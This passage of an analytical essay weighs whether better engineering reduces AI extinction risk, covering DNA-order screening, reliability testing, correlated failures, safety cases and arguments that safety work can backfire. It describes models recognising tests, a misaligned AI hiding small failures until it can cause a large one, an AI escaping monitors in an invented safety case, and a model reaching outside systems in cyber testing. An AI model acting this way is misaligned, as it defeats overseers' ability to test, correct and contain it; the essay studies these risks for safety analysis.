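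According to AISI's 2025 report, models with public weights were four to eight months behind the best private ones. A jailbreak-proof private model would therefore have kept a dangerous ability out of public hands for less than a year, unless the developers of the public models removed that ability from them. AISI argues that such a delay is still worthwhile because it gives governments and companies time to prepare other defences. The delay is lost if someone steals the private model's weights.

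In the third case, the developer is the attacker. Vassilev defines a guardrail's policy as the one set by the organisation that hosts the model. If that organisation wants a weapon, even perfect guardrails would only enforce its wishes.

Good engineering can stop a single employee who intends extinction, for example by requiring a second person to approve any change to the filters and by keeping logs that neither of them can delete. If the company's leaders are the attackers, they can remove both controls. But they would still have to buy equipment and biological materials from other companies, which can have their own safeguards.

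### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialised suppliers. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the supplier screens each order by comparing it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer is suspicious, then fills, delays or refuses it. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a private model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

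In 2023 three scientists, including Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, used AI to design variants of a known toxin. They sent the designs to four DNA suppliers, and nearly all passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger follow-up study in which screening software at first missed thousands of AI-designed variants. After its makers repaired the software, it caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, as Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec.

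The researchers ran these tests on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be harmful, so some of the sequences that got through might do nothing. A toxin also can't spread from person to person. The study is therefore better evidence about software quality than about extinction risk. The software maintenance went well, since researchers found a serious flaw and suppliers had a fix before the details became public.

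Screening software may miss new threats because it looks for sequences that resemble known ones, and this flaw may be harder to fix than the last. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre considers it a significant challenge to predict which newly created proteins would be dangerous. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published AI-designed genomes for 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but they show that AI can contribute to the design of a complete virus.

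Screening is much more useful if suppliers also report the orders they stop. Suppose each dangerous order had an independent 3 percent chance of getting through. An attacker who kept trying would, on average, have about 32 orders stopped before one succeeded. Reporting those orders would give the police about 32 chances to investigate, whereas without reports the attacker would lose only time and money.

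### Is screening required by law?

In the United States in late 2026, software quality can only partly stop people who intend extinction. On 5 November the White House issued a policy for anyone who receives federal money for life-science research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these researchers may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to check every customer, report suspicious orders and use screening software that NIST has verified. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

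The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy also covers only new machines, not those already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NIST has received no guaranteed funding for its part of the work.

California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September, that forbids suppliers to make DNA in the state or sell it to customers there unless they follow a 2024 federal screening framework. Violations can cost up to $5,000 a day, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The federal government has just replaced that framework, so suppliers may have to follow two sets of rules. Under the California law, suppliers declare their own compliance, whereas NIST will test them under the federal policy.

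Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole country. Several large suppliers support the Senate bill, according to the office of Senator Cotton, one of its sponsors. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. A national law would still leave out foreign suppliers, and China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins thinks foreign companies may adopt screening anyway if they need it to sell in the American market (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

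### The many and the few

Even ambitious targets for screening orders would let some dangerous ones through. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 suppliers in 100 screened their orders and 90 percent of those recognised a dangerous order, 72 would stop it and 28 would fill it. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would probably fail, but one who knew which suppliers to avoid would not. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to make it hard to find out which suppliers are lax.

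This is why the share of attempts that a safeguard stops can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people try to cause extinction, and only ten of them are skilled and patient (all the figures are invented):

| | Unskilled or careless | Skilled and patient |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 990 | 10 |
| Each person's chance of success without safeguards | 1 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Share that safeguards stop | 99% | 30% |
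| Group's total risk without safeguards | 990 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Group's total risk with safeguards | 10 in a million | 700 in a million |

The safeguards stop 98 percent of the attempts but reduce the total risk by only 64 percent, because almost all the remaining risk comes from seven skilled attackers. Even if the safeguards stopped no skilled attackers, the risk would fall by about half.

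The example treats the number of skilled attackers as fixed, but AI could increase it. ARI, an advocacy group that supports the Senate bill, claims in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026) that about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses. This figure is rough at best, but if it is even close, the main protection so far has been that hardly any of these people want to. Suppose one person in a million would kill everyone if they could. A group of 100,000 would probably include no such person, but if AI gave 100 million people the same ability, there would be about 100. A model's safeguards may be useful mainly because they prevent this increase, even if they never stop a professional virologist.

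Extinction is also harder to cause than a pandemic. The RAND study found that even a combination of pathogens would probably leave isolated communities alive, so an attacker would have to succeed several times, and each attempt could fail. But the attempts are not independent, since a supplier that doesn't screen one order won't screen the next.

A government would face the fewest obstacles, because it could develop its own model, make its own DNA and exempt its laboratories from every rule. Better software could do almost nothing to stop it. This case is unlikely because a government that caused extinction would kill its own people too.

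Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

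## How could anyone show that the quality is high enough when one failure is final?

Testing alone can't show that an AI system is safe enough if its first serious failure could kill everyone. Some critical equipment in airliners has to fail less than once in a billion hours. To be 95 percent confident of that from tests alone, engineers would have to run one machine for about 342,000 years without a failure. They can add proofs, backup systems and arguments about the design, and set all of it out in a document for others to challenge. That justifies more confidence than tests do, but almost every part of it is weaker for trained models. How much confidence people need in advance depends on whether developers will see smaller failures first and learn from them what to fix, and researchers disagree about that.

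### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails *r* times an hour on average, at a constant rate. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵀ, where e is about 2.718. Even a bad system can have a lucky run, so the tester needs one so long that a system with failure rate *r* would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

e⁻ʳᵀ = 0.05, so *rT* ≈ 3 and *T* ≈ 3/*r*.

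For a rate of one in a billion per hour, *T* is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Running 10,000 machines at once would cut this to 34 years. A single failure during that time would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one machine would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and testing 10,000 machines together until one failed would still take 114 years.

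A limit of one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Airlines do eventually collect this kind of evidence, but they carry passengers while collecting it. If each of the 22,000 jets in Daniels's review flew 3,000 hours a year, together they would take about 45 years to fly 3 billion hours.

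Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the odds for a tester who starts out knowing nothing about a system and then sees it run without failure. The chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is one in two. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of none in the next 9,000 is one in ten. To expect better odds, the tester needs some other reason to trust the system.

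Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures are fixed first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Reliability improved less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults.

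Tests work much better for modest targets. If an emergency shut-off works in all of 3,000 realistic trials, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Butler and Finelli allow that testing can confirm even extreme targets in one case, when a system acts rarely and engineers can test it quickly. If the system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough.

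Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and acknowledged that fast computers have made such testing more practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They found that their basic conclusion still held, though some requirements had become stricter. For example, the protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the limit for an earlier reactor.

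No test can measure how often a system causes extinction, so engineers have to infer that risk from failures they can count in parts of the system, such as a monitor missing a forbidden action.

### Small risks over a long time

A risk that seems tolerable for one year may not be tolerable for a century. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of getting through 100 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 percent, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of extinction. The last column below applies the 3/*r* rule, with years in place of hours:

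| Risk each year | Risk over a century | Years without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 3 million |

If ten developers each ran a separate risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 100 a year, close to the first row of the table. The table is based on a constant risk, though. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every decade as engineers learned, the total over a century would be about 2 percent.

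Proof offers a different way to show that quality is high enough. A program with no faults never fails, however long it runs, so checks that look for faults provide evidence of what Littlewood and Strigini call the "probability of perfection". If engineers are 99 percent sure that a proved kernel contains no dangerous fault, the risk from such faults can't exceed 1 percent, whether the kernel runs for a year or a thousand. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Bug hunts by Yang and Fonseca have since provided some of that evidence for compilers and distributed systems, but nobody can prove a large trained model free of dangerous behaviour.

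### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers usually make a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding backups. Suppose three programs vote on every answer and each is wrong once in 1,000 answers. If their mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same answer about three times in a million. But if a tenth of each program's mistakes are on inputs that all three get wrong, the vote will be wrong about once in 10,000 answers, more than thirty times as often.

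John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

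Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07 percent. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but remembered only one of the two arrangements in which they do. The group's most experienced programmer of real-time systems made several mistakes that others also made.

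Littlewood and Strigini explain how even programs written entirely separately can fail together. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and every program gets a tenth of those wrong and all the easy ones right. Each program then fails once in 1,000 times. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million times, but they fail together once in 10,000 because the same inputs are hard for both.

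Algirdas Avižienis, the leading advocate of the method, and his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They said that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a casual process and too few acceptance tests. In their own study, the critics had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and had found only one identical pair among those faults.

In 1990 Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that faults need not be identical to matter, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not measured how often that happened. Where failure rates had been reported, the programs in the critics' published studies had also failed more often than Knight and Leveson's. The best answer to the critics was a separate NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics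 had worked on. It used a process close to the critics' own and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The objection that the programmers were students is also weaker than it looks, because professionals might make fewer mistakes, but the hard inputs would still be hard for all of them. A fairer criticism, which Knight and Leveson made themselves, is that they studied one small program, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

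Voting still made failures much rarer. On average, a group of three programs failed 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed only about once in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

The engineer also cannot check by testing whether the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and that fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the engineer might conclude that the programs were independent, even though they would fail together hundreds of times more often than independent programs would.

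Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made code cheap to produce. Versions written by a single model could easily share more mistakes than those written by the 27 students. Developers who use several models to monitor another face the same problem, because models trained on much the same text may overlook the same things. A hostile AI would also be looking for what the monitors overlook, whereas the experiment tested the programs on random radar data.

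### When the system can recognise the test

The 3/*r* rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Neither assumption holds for long with a trained model, because its users keep finding new tasks for it and its developer keeps retraining it. Strictly speaking, every retraining produces a new system with no test record.

If a developer's last ten models all turned out to be safe, there could still be about an 8 percent chance that the next one isn't. This estimate uses a formula that Littlewood and Strigini considered for software in general. If each product is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, then after *n* successes in *n* trials the expected chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten safe models. The risk is probably higher than that, because the formula treats the next model as similar to the earlier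 ones, and developers build new models to be more capable.

A newer difficulty is that models can distinguish tests from real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this has become more common, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Ordinary software can also behave differently under test, but usually by accident, whereas a misaligned model could do so in order to be released.

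Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 tests, but it recognised 2,700 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever it does in real use. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised every test, the developer can't claim any limit on the failure rate. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, but they can only estimate how many the model still recognises. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it took real computers for simulated ones.

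### Claims, arguments and evidence

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, engineers in several dangerous industries combine different kinds in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements: a claim, which is either true or false; evidence that establishes facts, such as test results; and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

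As an invented example, a developer wants to test overnight how well a model can hack. The main claim is that the model will not affect any computer outside the isolated test environment. The argument is that the model could get out only through the network or with a person's help, and that a monitor would stop it if the network barrier failed. Each part then needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
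|---|---|---|
| The network barrier will hold | It held in the last 3,000 test runs | Tonight's run uses different settings |
| If the barrier fails, the monitor will stop the model in time | It stopped 300 staged escapes out of 300 | The model finds a method that nobody staged |
| No employee will let the model out | Opening a connection takes two people's approval | The model deceives both |

By the 3/*r* rule, the barrier fails in fewer than 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor misses fewer than 1 escape in 100. If these failures are independent, an escape through the network should happen in fewer than 1 run in 100,000. But if the barrier and the monitor read their settings from the same file, one typing error could disable both, and the true rate might be close to 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who asked about the third column could discover the shared file before the test. The developer could then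 give each system its own file, which would probably improve safety more than another thousand runs.

This case is fairly manageable because it covers one night and doesn't depend on the model's goals. A case for releasing the model to the public is much harder to make. The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, whatever its goals. This works for weak models but stops working as they become more capable. Lee and colleagues describe another common argument, that a system is no worse than an existing one, although often nobody has certified the existing one. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of ten successive models is 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the system that preceded all ten.

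In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had tightened its controls the previous month, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing, and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It makes sense to apply the requirement to training because a model that can act during training may do harm long before anyone decides whether to release it. Developers would have to revise the case as the run went on, since its evidence would describe a weaker model than the one in training.

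Academic work on the method has grown quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for problems that older industries rarely had, such as a supplier changing a model without notice. They tried the templates on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. The trial was useful, but that system is very different from one that could threaten everyone.

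Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case can look convincing when nobody understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they blame hurried schedules and documents written by AI. They want whoever approves a system to state what they do and don't understand, and to show that they can explain the case, use it to make predictions and challenge it. As an example, they worked through an imaginary robot company's decision to let an AI agent write its code. They had to address awkward questions of timing, including what to do about code already in robots that customers had bought. They have devised tests for the person making the decision but have not yet given them to anyone.

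### A safety case that hid the danger

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot pipe, a hazard that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years before the crash. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that preparing it had been the best opportunity to find the danger. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe, treated the case as paperwork to confirm this, and left many hazards unresolved. The finished document then reassured people who might otherwise have kept looking.

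An AI developer would face the same temptation, with more money at stake and less time. Its engineers would be gathering evidence for a conclusion their employer already wanted.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method and reform it. He recommended shorter documents that the people who operate the aircraft could understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what might go wrong. Barrett and colleagues use a newer version of the method, Assurance 2.0, which also requires those making a safety case to set out the case against their own claim.

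The reply is reasonable, since without a safety case the Nimrod's hazards would have been no smaller and its engineers' assumptions would have been harder to trace. But it doesn't show that reviewers can tell a bad case from a good one before an accident. Nobody looked closely enough at the Nimrod's case until the aircraft crashed, and after an extinction nobody would be left to look. Researchers could test reviewers by planting serious errors in several safety cases and counting how many they find.

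### Must the first failure be fatal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will get only one try, because developers can experiment safely only on AIs that are too weak to take over the world. Whatever developers learn then has to work on the first AI that is strong enough, despite that critical difference. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Parnas had made much the same complaint about the missile shield, which would have been used for real only once.

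Jan Leike of Anthropic disagrees about how sudden the change will be. He told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue because he thinks no new model will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He argues that new models need enormous investment, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a very smooth trend. On this view, developers can fail many times and learn from their failures.

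Researchers can also produce failures on purpose, as they did in the experiments with insecure code and rigged programming tests. Evan Hubinger values such experiments because they let researchers practise.

Garriga-Alonso's argument is good evidence against a sudden leap from harmless to unstoppable AI, but weaker evidence that lessons from weaker AI will apply to stronger AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because far more actions, including deception, then become possible. That could happen even if AI improves gradually. Leike partly concedes this when he says that researchers are working "on easy mode".

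The disagreement is about what share of potentially fatal problems would first appear in a form people could survive, and how often developers would then fix the cause. If the figures were 90 percent and 80 percent (both invented), learning from small failures would remove 72 percent of the risk. If only 10 percent of the problems gave such a warning, it would remove 8 percent of the risk, and no more than 10 percent even if developers fixed every cause.

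Ordinary faults usually give warning, because they cause failures whenever they are triggered, whether the stakes are small or large. A misaligned AI that expected its developers to correct it after a small failure would have a reason to avoid small failures until it could succeed in causing a large one. Current models often fail visibly, which supports Leike's view for now. A long period with fewer visible failures would be harder to interpret, because either better engineering or better concealment would produce it.

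## Could better engineering make the danger greater?

Better engineering could make the danger greater if it helps developers build more powerful AI, or persuades people to trust AI with more, without making failure less deadly. Three philosophers argue that safety measures are harmful for this reason whenever failure is certain. Their conclusion follows from their premises, but early failures would save lives only if they led people to stop or change course. The argument is weakest against engineering that protects the world outside the AI, such as securing the power grid.

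### The doomed climber

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) describes a hypothetical rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

- AI will have a serious safety failure sooner or later.
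- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
- With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI grows more powerful every year, and the chance of a failure each year is 50 percent without safeguards and 20 percent with them. A failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the potential death toll would grow tenfold each year until a failure would kill everyone.

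| Year of the first failure | Deaths | Chance without safeguards | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 million | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 10 million | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 100 million | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 1 billion | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| 7 or later | Everyone | 1.6% | 26.2% |

The safeguards more than halve the yearly chance of a failure, but they raise the chance that the first failure kills everyone from 1.6 percent to 26 percent.

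Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterile surgical instruments and aircraft maintenance checklists from this argument because these don't obviously make anything more dangerous over time. By the same test, the argument would cover methods that make a model behave well enough for its developer to sell it and fund a stronger one, but not software that screens DNA orders, since that doesn't help anyone build a more powerful model.

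### Does an early failure end the climb?

The table counts only the first failure. A climber who falls from four feet has to start again from the ground, but after an AI disaster the developers would still have their models, chips and research. If they carried on, a failure in the second year would not protect anyone from another in the seventh.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and a bystander can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but is plainly right. They answer that later AI disasters are less certain than the terrorist's plans, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which could make the final disaster happen sooner.

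The answer about the town is reasonable, but it depends on people learning from disasters. When others defend safety measures by arguing that people learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues reply that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. That doubt also weakens their own case, because an early disaster has little benefit if people don't learn much from it.

In a later paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that if humanity's best hope is a ban on more powerful AI, people should use accidents to win support for it. In that case, engineering that prevents small disasters could remove the pressure for a ban. But allowing thousands of deaths for the sake of a ban that might never come would be very hard to defend, and a failure can also serve as a warning without killing anyone. OpenAI paused a large training run in 2026 after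 a warning of this kind. Good monitoring makes such warnings more likely.

### Optimism, mitigation and the published replies

An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. Suppose the safeguards in the example halved the chance of failure every year, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on. There would be a 65 percent chance that AI never failed, and a 0.4 percent chance that its first failure killed everyone, compared with 1.6 percent without safeguards.

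Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve like this:

- Safety depends on fallible people and devices, including regulators, programmers and off switches.
- Each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas doing damage takes no aim.
- Even if AI improves safety and danger equally, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens the worse it will be.

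Formal verification partly answers the point about programmers. The argument about perfection is strongest if the possible harm is unlimited, because safety would then have to become almost perfect. Cappelen and colleagues think the harm may be unlimited, since an AI could torture people forever as well as kill them. But the number of deaths is limited, so preventing extinction only requires the total risk to stay low. The point about chance is harder to answer, because one bad year might be enough to cause extinction.

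Mitigation means making the fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues think this is even harder than prevention, just as smoothing out a ripple in a pond is harder than making one. Mitigation could also make the timing of failures less predictable. In the example, a failure in year 4 would kill 10 million people. If it were equally likely to come in year 2 or year 6 instead, the average death toll would be about 500 million.

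They concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea", because the handles make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab. Secure software in power grids and laboratories is more like handles than chalk. It makes an AI's break-ins less likely and limits the damage if the AI has already escaped its developer's control.

Another response is that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this highly speculative, and even if it were true, extinction would be no less likely.

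Few people have replied to the paper. In early 2026 the University of Hong Kong's record of the article listed no citations in Scopus, an index of academic journals. The most direct objections are short comments under a forum post of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract. One reader asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That is too harsh, since readers can reject any of the premises, but the argument does depend heavily on the certainty of failure. Another reader objected that the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky want is a halt, which would mean not climbing at all. A third comment was that people are rushing ahead even without a promising way to align AI. This is the most damaging objection, because developers who ignore an unsolved problem might also carry on after an early disaster.

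### Do people take more risks with safer AI?

People may drive faster if they feel safer, an effect researchers call risk compensation. The evidence for it is mixed. According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman linked seat-belt rules to more aggressive driving that cancelled part of their benefit, and in 2004 Hagel and Meeuwisse linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. These links don't prove that the equipment changed people's behaviour, since officials may require helmets where play is already getting rougher. In 1982 Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim that people maintain a target level of risk. If he were entirely right, safety devices would achieve nothing in the long run, but part of the benefit survived in Peltzman's study.

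Competition could make the effect larger for AI. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company will accept a 10 percent chance of disaster to beat its rivals, and each unit of performance adds one percentage point of risk, so the company stops at 10 units. If a safety breakthrough then halves the risk per unit, the company goes up to 20 units, and the risk is still 10 percent. But if nobody yet knows how to build anything beyond 12 units, the company stops there, and the risk falls to 6 percent.

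A reckless company would have been at 12 units from the start, so the breakthrough would cut its risk from 12 percent to 6. So a small improvement in safety may reduce risk most at the companies that care least about safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* reaches the same conclusion using the full model. It adds that an improvement can raise the total risk only under restrictive assumptions, which it describes as highly unlikely to hold in practice. But the model leaves out the possibility that safety research also raises the limit on performance.

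Regulation can stop companies from responding to a safety gain by taking more risk, but its effect depends heavily on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a different model and finds that weak rules can backfire if they apply only to firms that adapt an AI for particular uses. It also finds that suitable standards for both those firms and the AI's creators lead to more safety and better performance than no rules. Both models show what could happen rather than measuring how real companies behave.

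People respond to how safe a system seems, which may differ from how safe it is. The makers of the Therac-25 trusted faulty software enough to leave out the older model's hardware safeguards. A misleading safety case can create the same false confidence. Even sound research can make people less careful. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents ways to read and adjust a model's internal activity, acknowledges that such work might make people worry less about deceptive AI and encourage companies or countries to race harder.

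In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a forum post from November 2025, Wei Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see that it has a serious problem. Solving visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve hidden ones. Ordinary bugs are among the easiest problems to see, so his argument applies strongly to software quality. Dai would rather researchers worked on making hidden problems visible.

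One commenter doubts that visible problems stop anyone, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI's pause in 2026 supports Dai's view, though a pause is much less than a decision never to release a model. Dai also mentions a reply, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve the easier problems before they can work on the harder ones. This is often true of engineering; for example, researchers can't safely study how a model deceives people if it can escape its test environment.

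If each use of AI became ten times safer, failures would increase only if people used AI more than ten times as much. But the risk of extinction depends far more on how AI is used than on how much. Having AI run a thousand more vaccine stores would add almost nothing to that risk, whereas giving one AI the authority to launch missiles could add a great deal. Risk compensation would outweigh the benefit of better software if a government trusted that software enough to give it such authority.

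### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some work that developers describe as safety research mainly makes AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general abilities. On many tests, the scores closely followed both general ability and the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score on such a test as progress on safety.

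Those models are now old, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar confusion. A system that recognises objects more reliably makes fewer mistakes, which looks like a gain in safety, but it may also be a better tool for surveillance. Whether it is safer depends on what people use it for.

Safety is still valuable when it is closely linked to ability. A model that knows more medicine is less likely to recommend a fatal dose. But if larger models get better at this anyway, a researcher who works on it adds little. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore advises researchers to improve safety beyond what would have happened by default, and to report how their work affects general ability as well as safety.

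By that standard, different kinds of engineering come out very differently:

| Work | Effect on safety | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a test environment's outside connections | The model can't reach other people's computers | Almost none |
| Repairing programming tests that a model can cheat | The model doesn't learn to cheat | It learns to program better |
| Building better proof checkers | Engineers can rule out more vulnerabilities | Developers can score a model's proofs automatically and train it on the results |
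| Making training software crash less often | Little | Developers can train larger models |

The crash-proof training software is the clearest case of engineering that could do more harm than good. The proof checkers are harder to judge. Engineering work is harmful on balance if it brings dangerous AI closer by more time than it saves the people trying to control it. For example, work that brought such AI forward by six months but saved safety researchers only two months would leave them four months worse off.

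### Does it take effort from more important work?

Time and money spent on code could have gone to alignment research or to agreements to slow AI down. The loss of people's time is probably small, because the work requires different skills. Someone who proves compilers correct may be a poor negotiator and may know little about how training shapes a model's aims. A comment on the forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* makes a similar complaint, that the movement attracts technical people who aren't drawn to policy work and may underestimate its usefulness.

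Money is easier to redirect than people, as the British Safeguarded AI programme's change of plan showed. A funder with a fixed budget has to choose what to support, and engineering is the wrong choice if the work it displaces would have reduced the risk more.

The post argues that without regulation, each new safeguard helps reckless companies pull ahead, because cautious companies slow down to adopt it while reckless ones ignore it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith also expects that companies may increase their systems' abilities faster if they invest less in alignment and take more risks.

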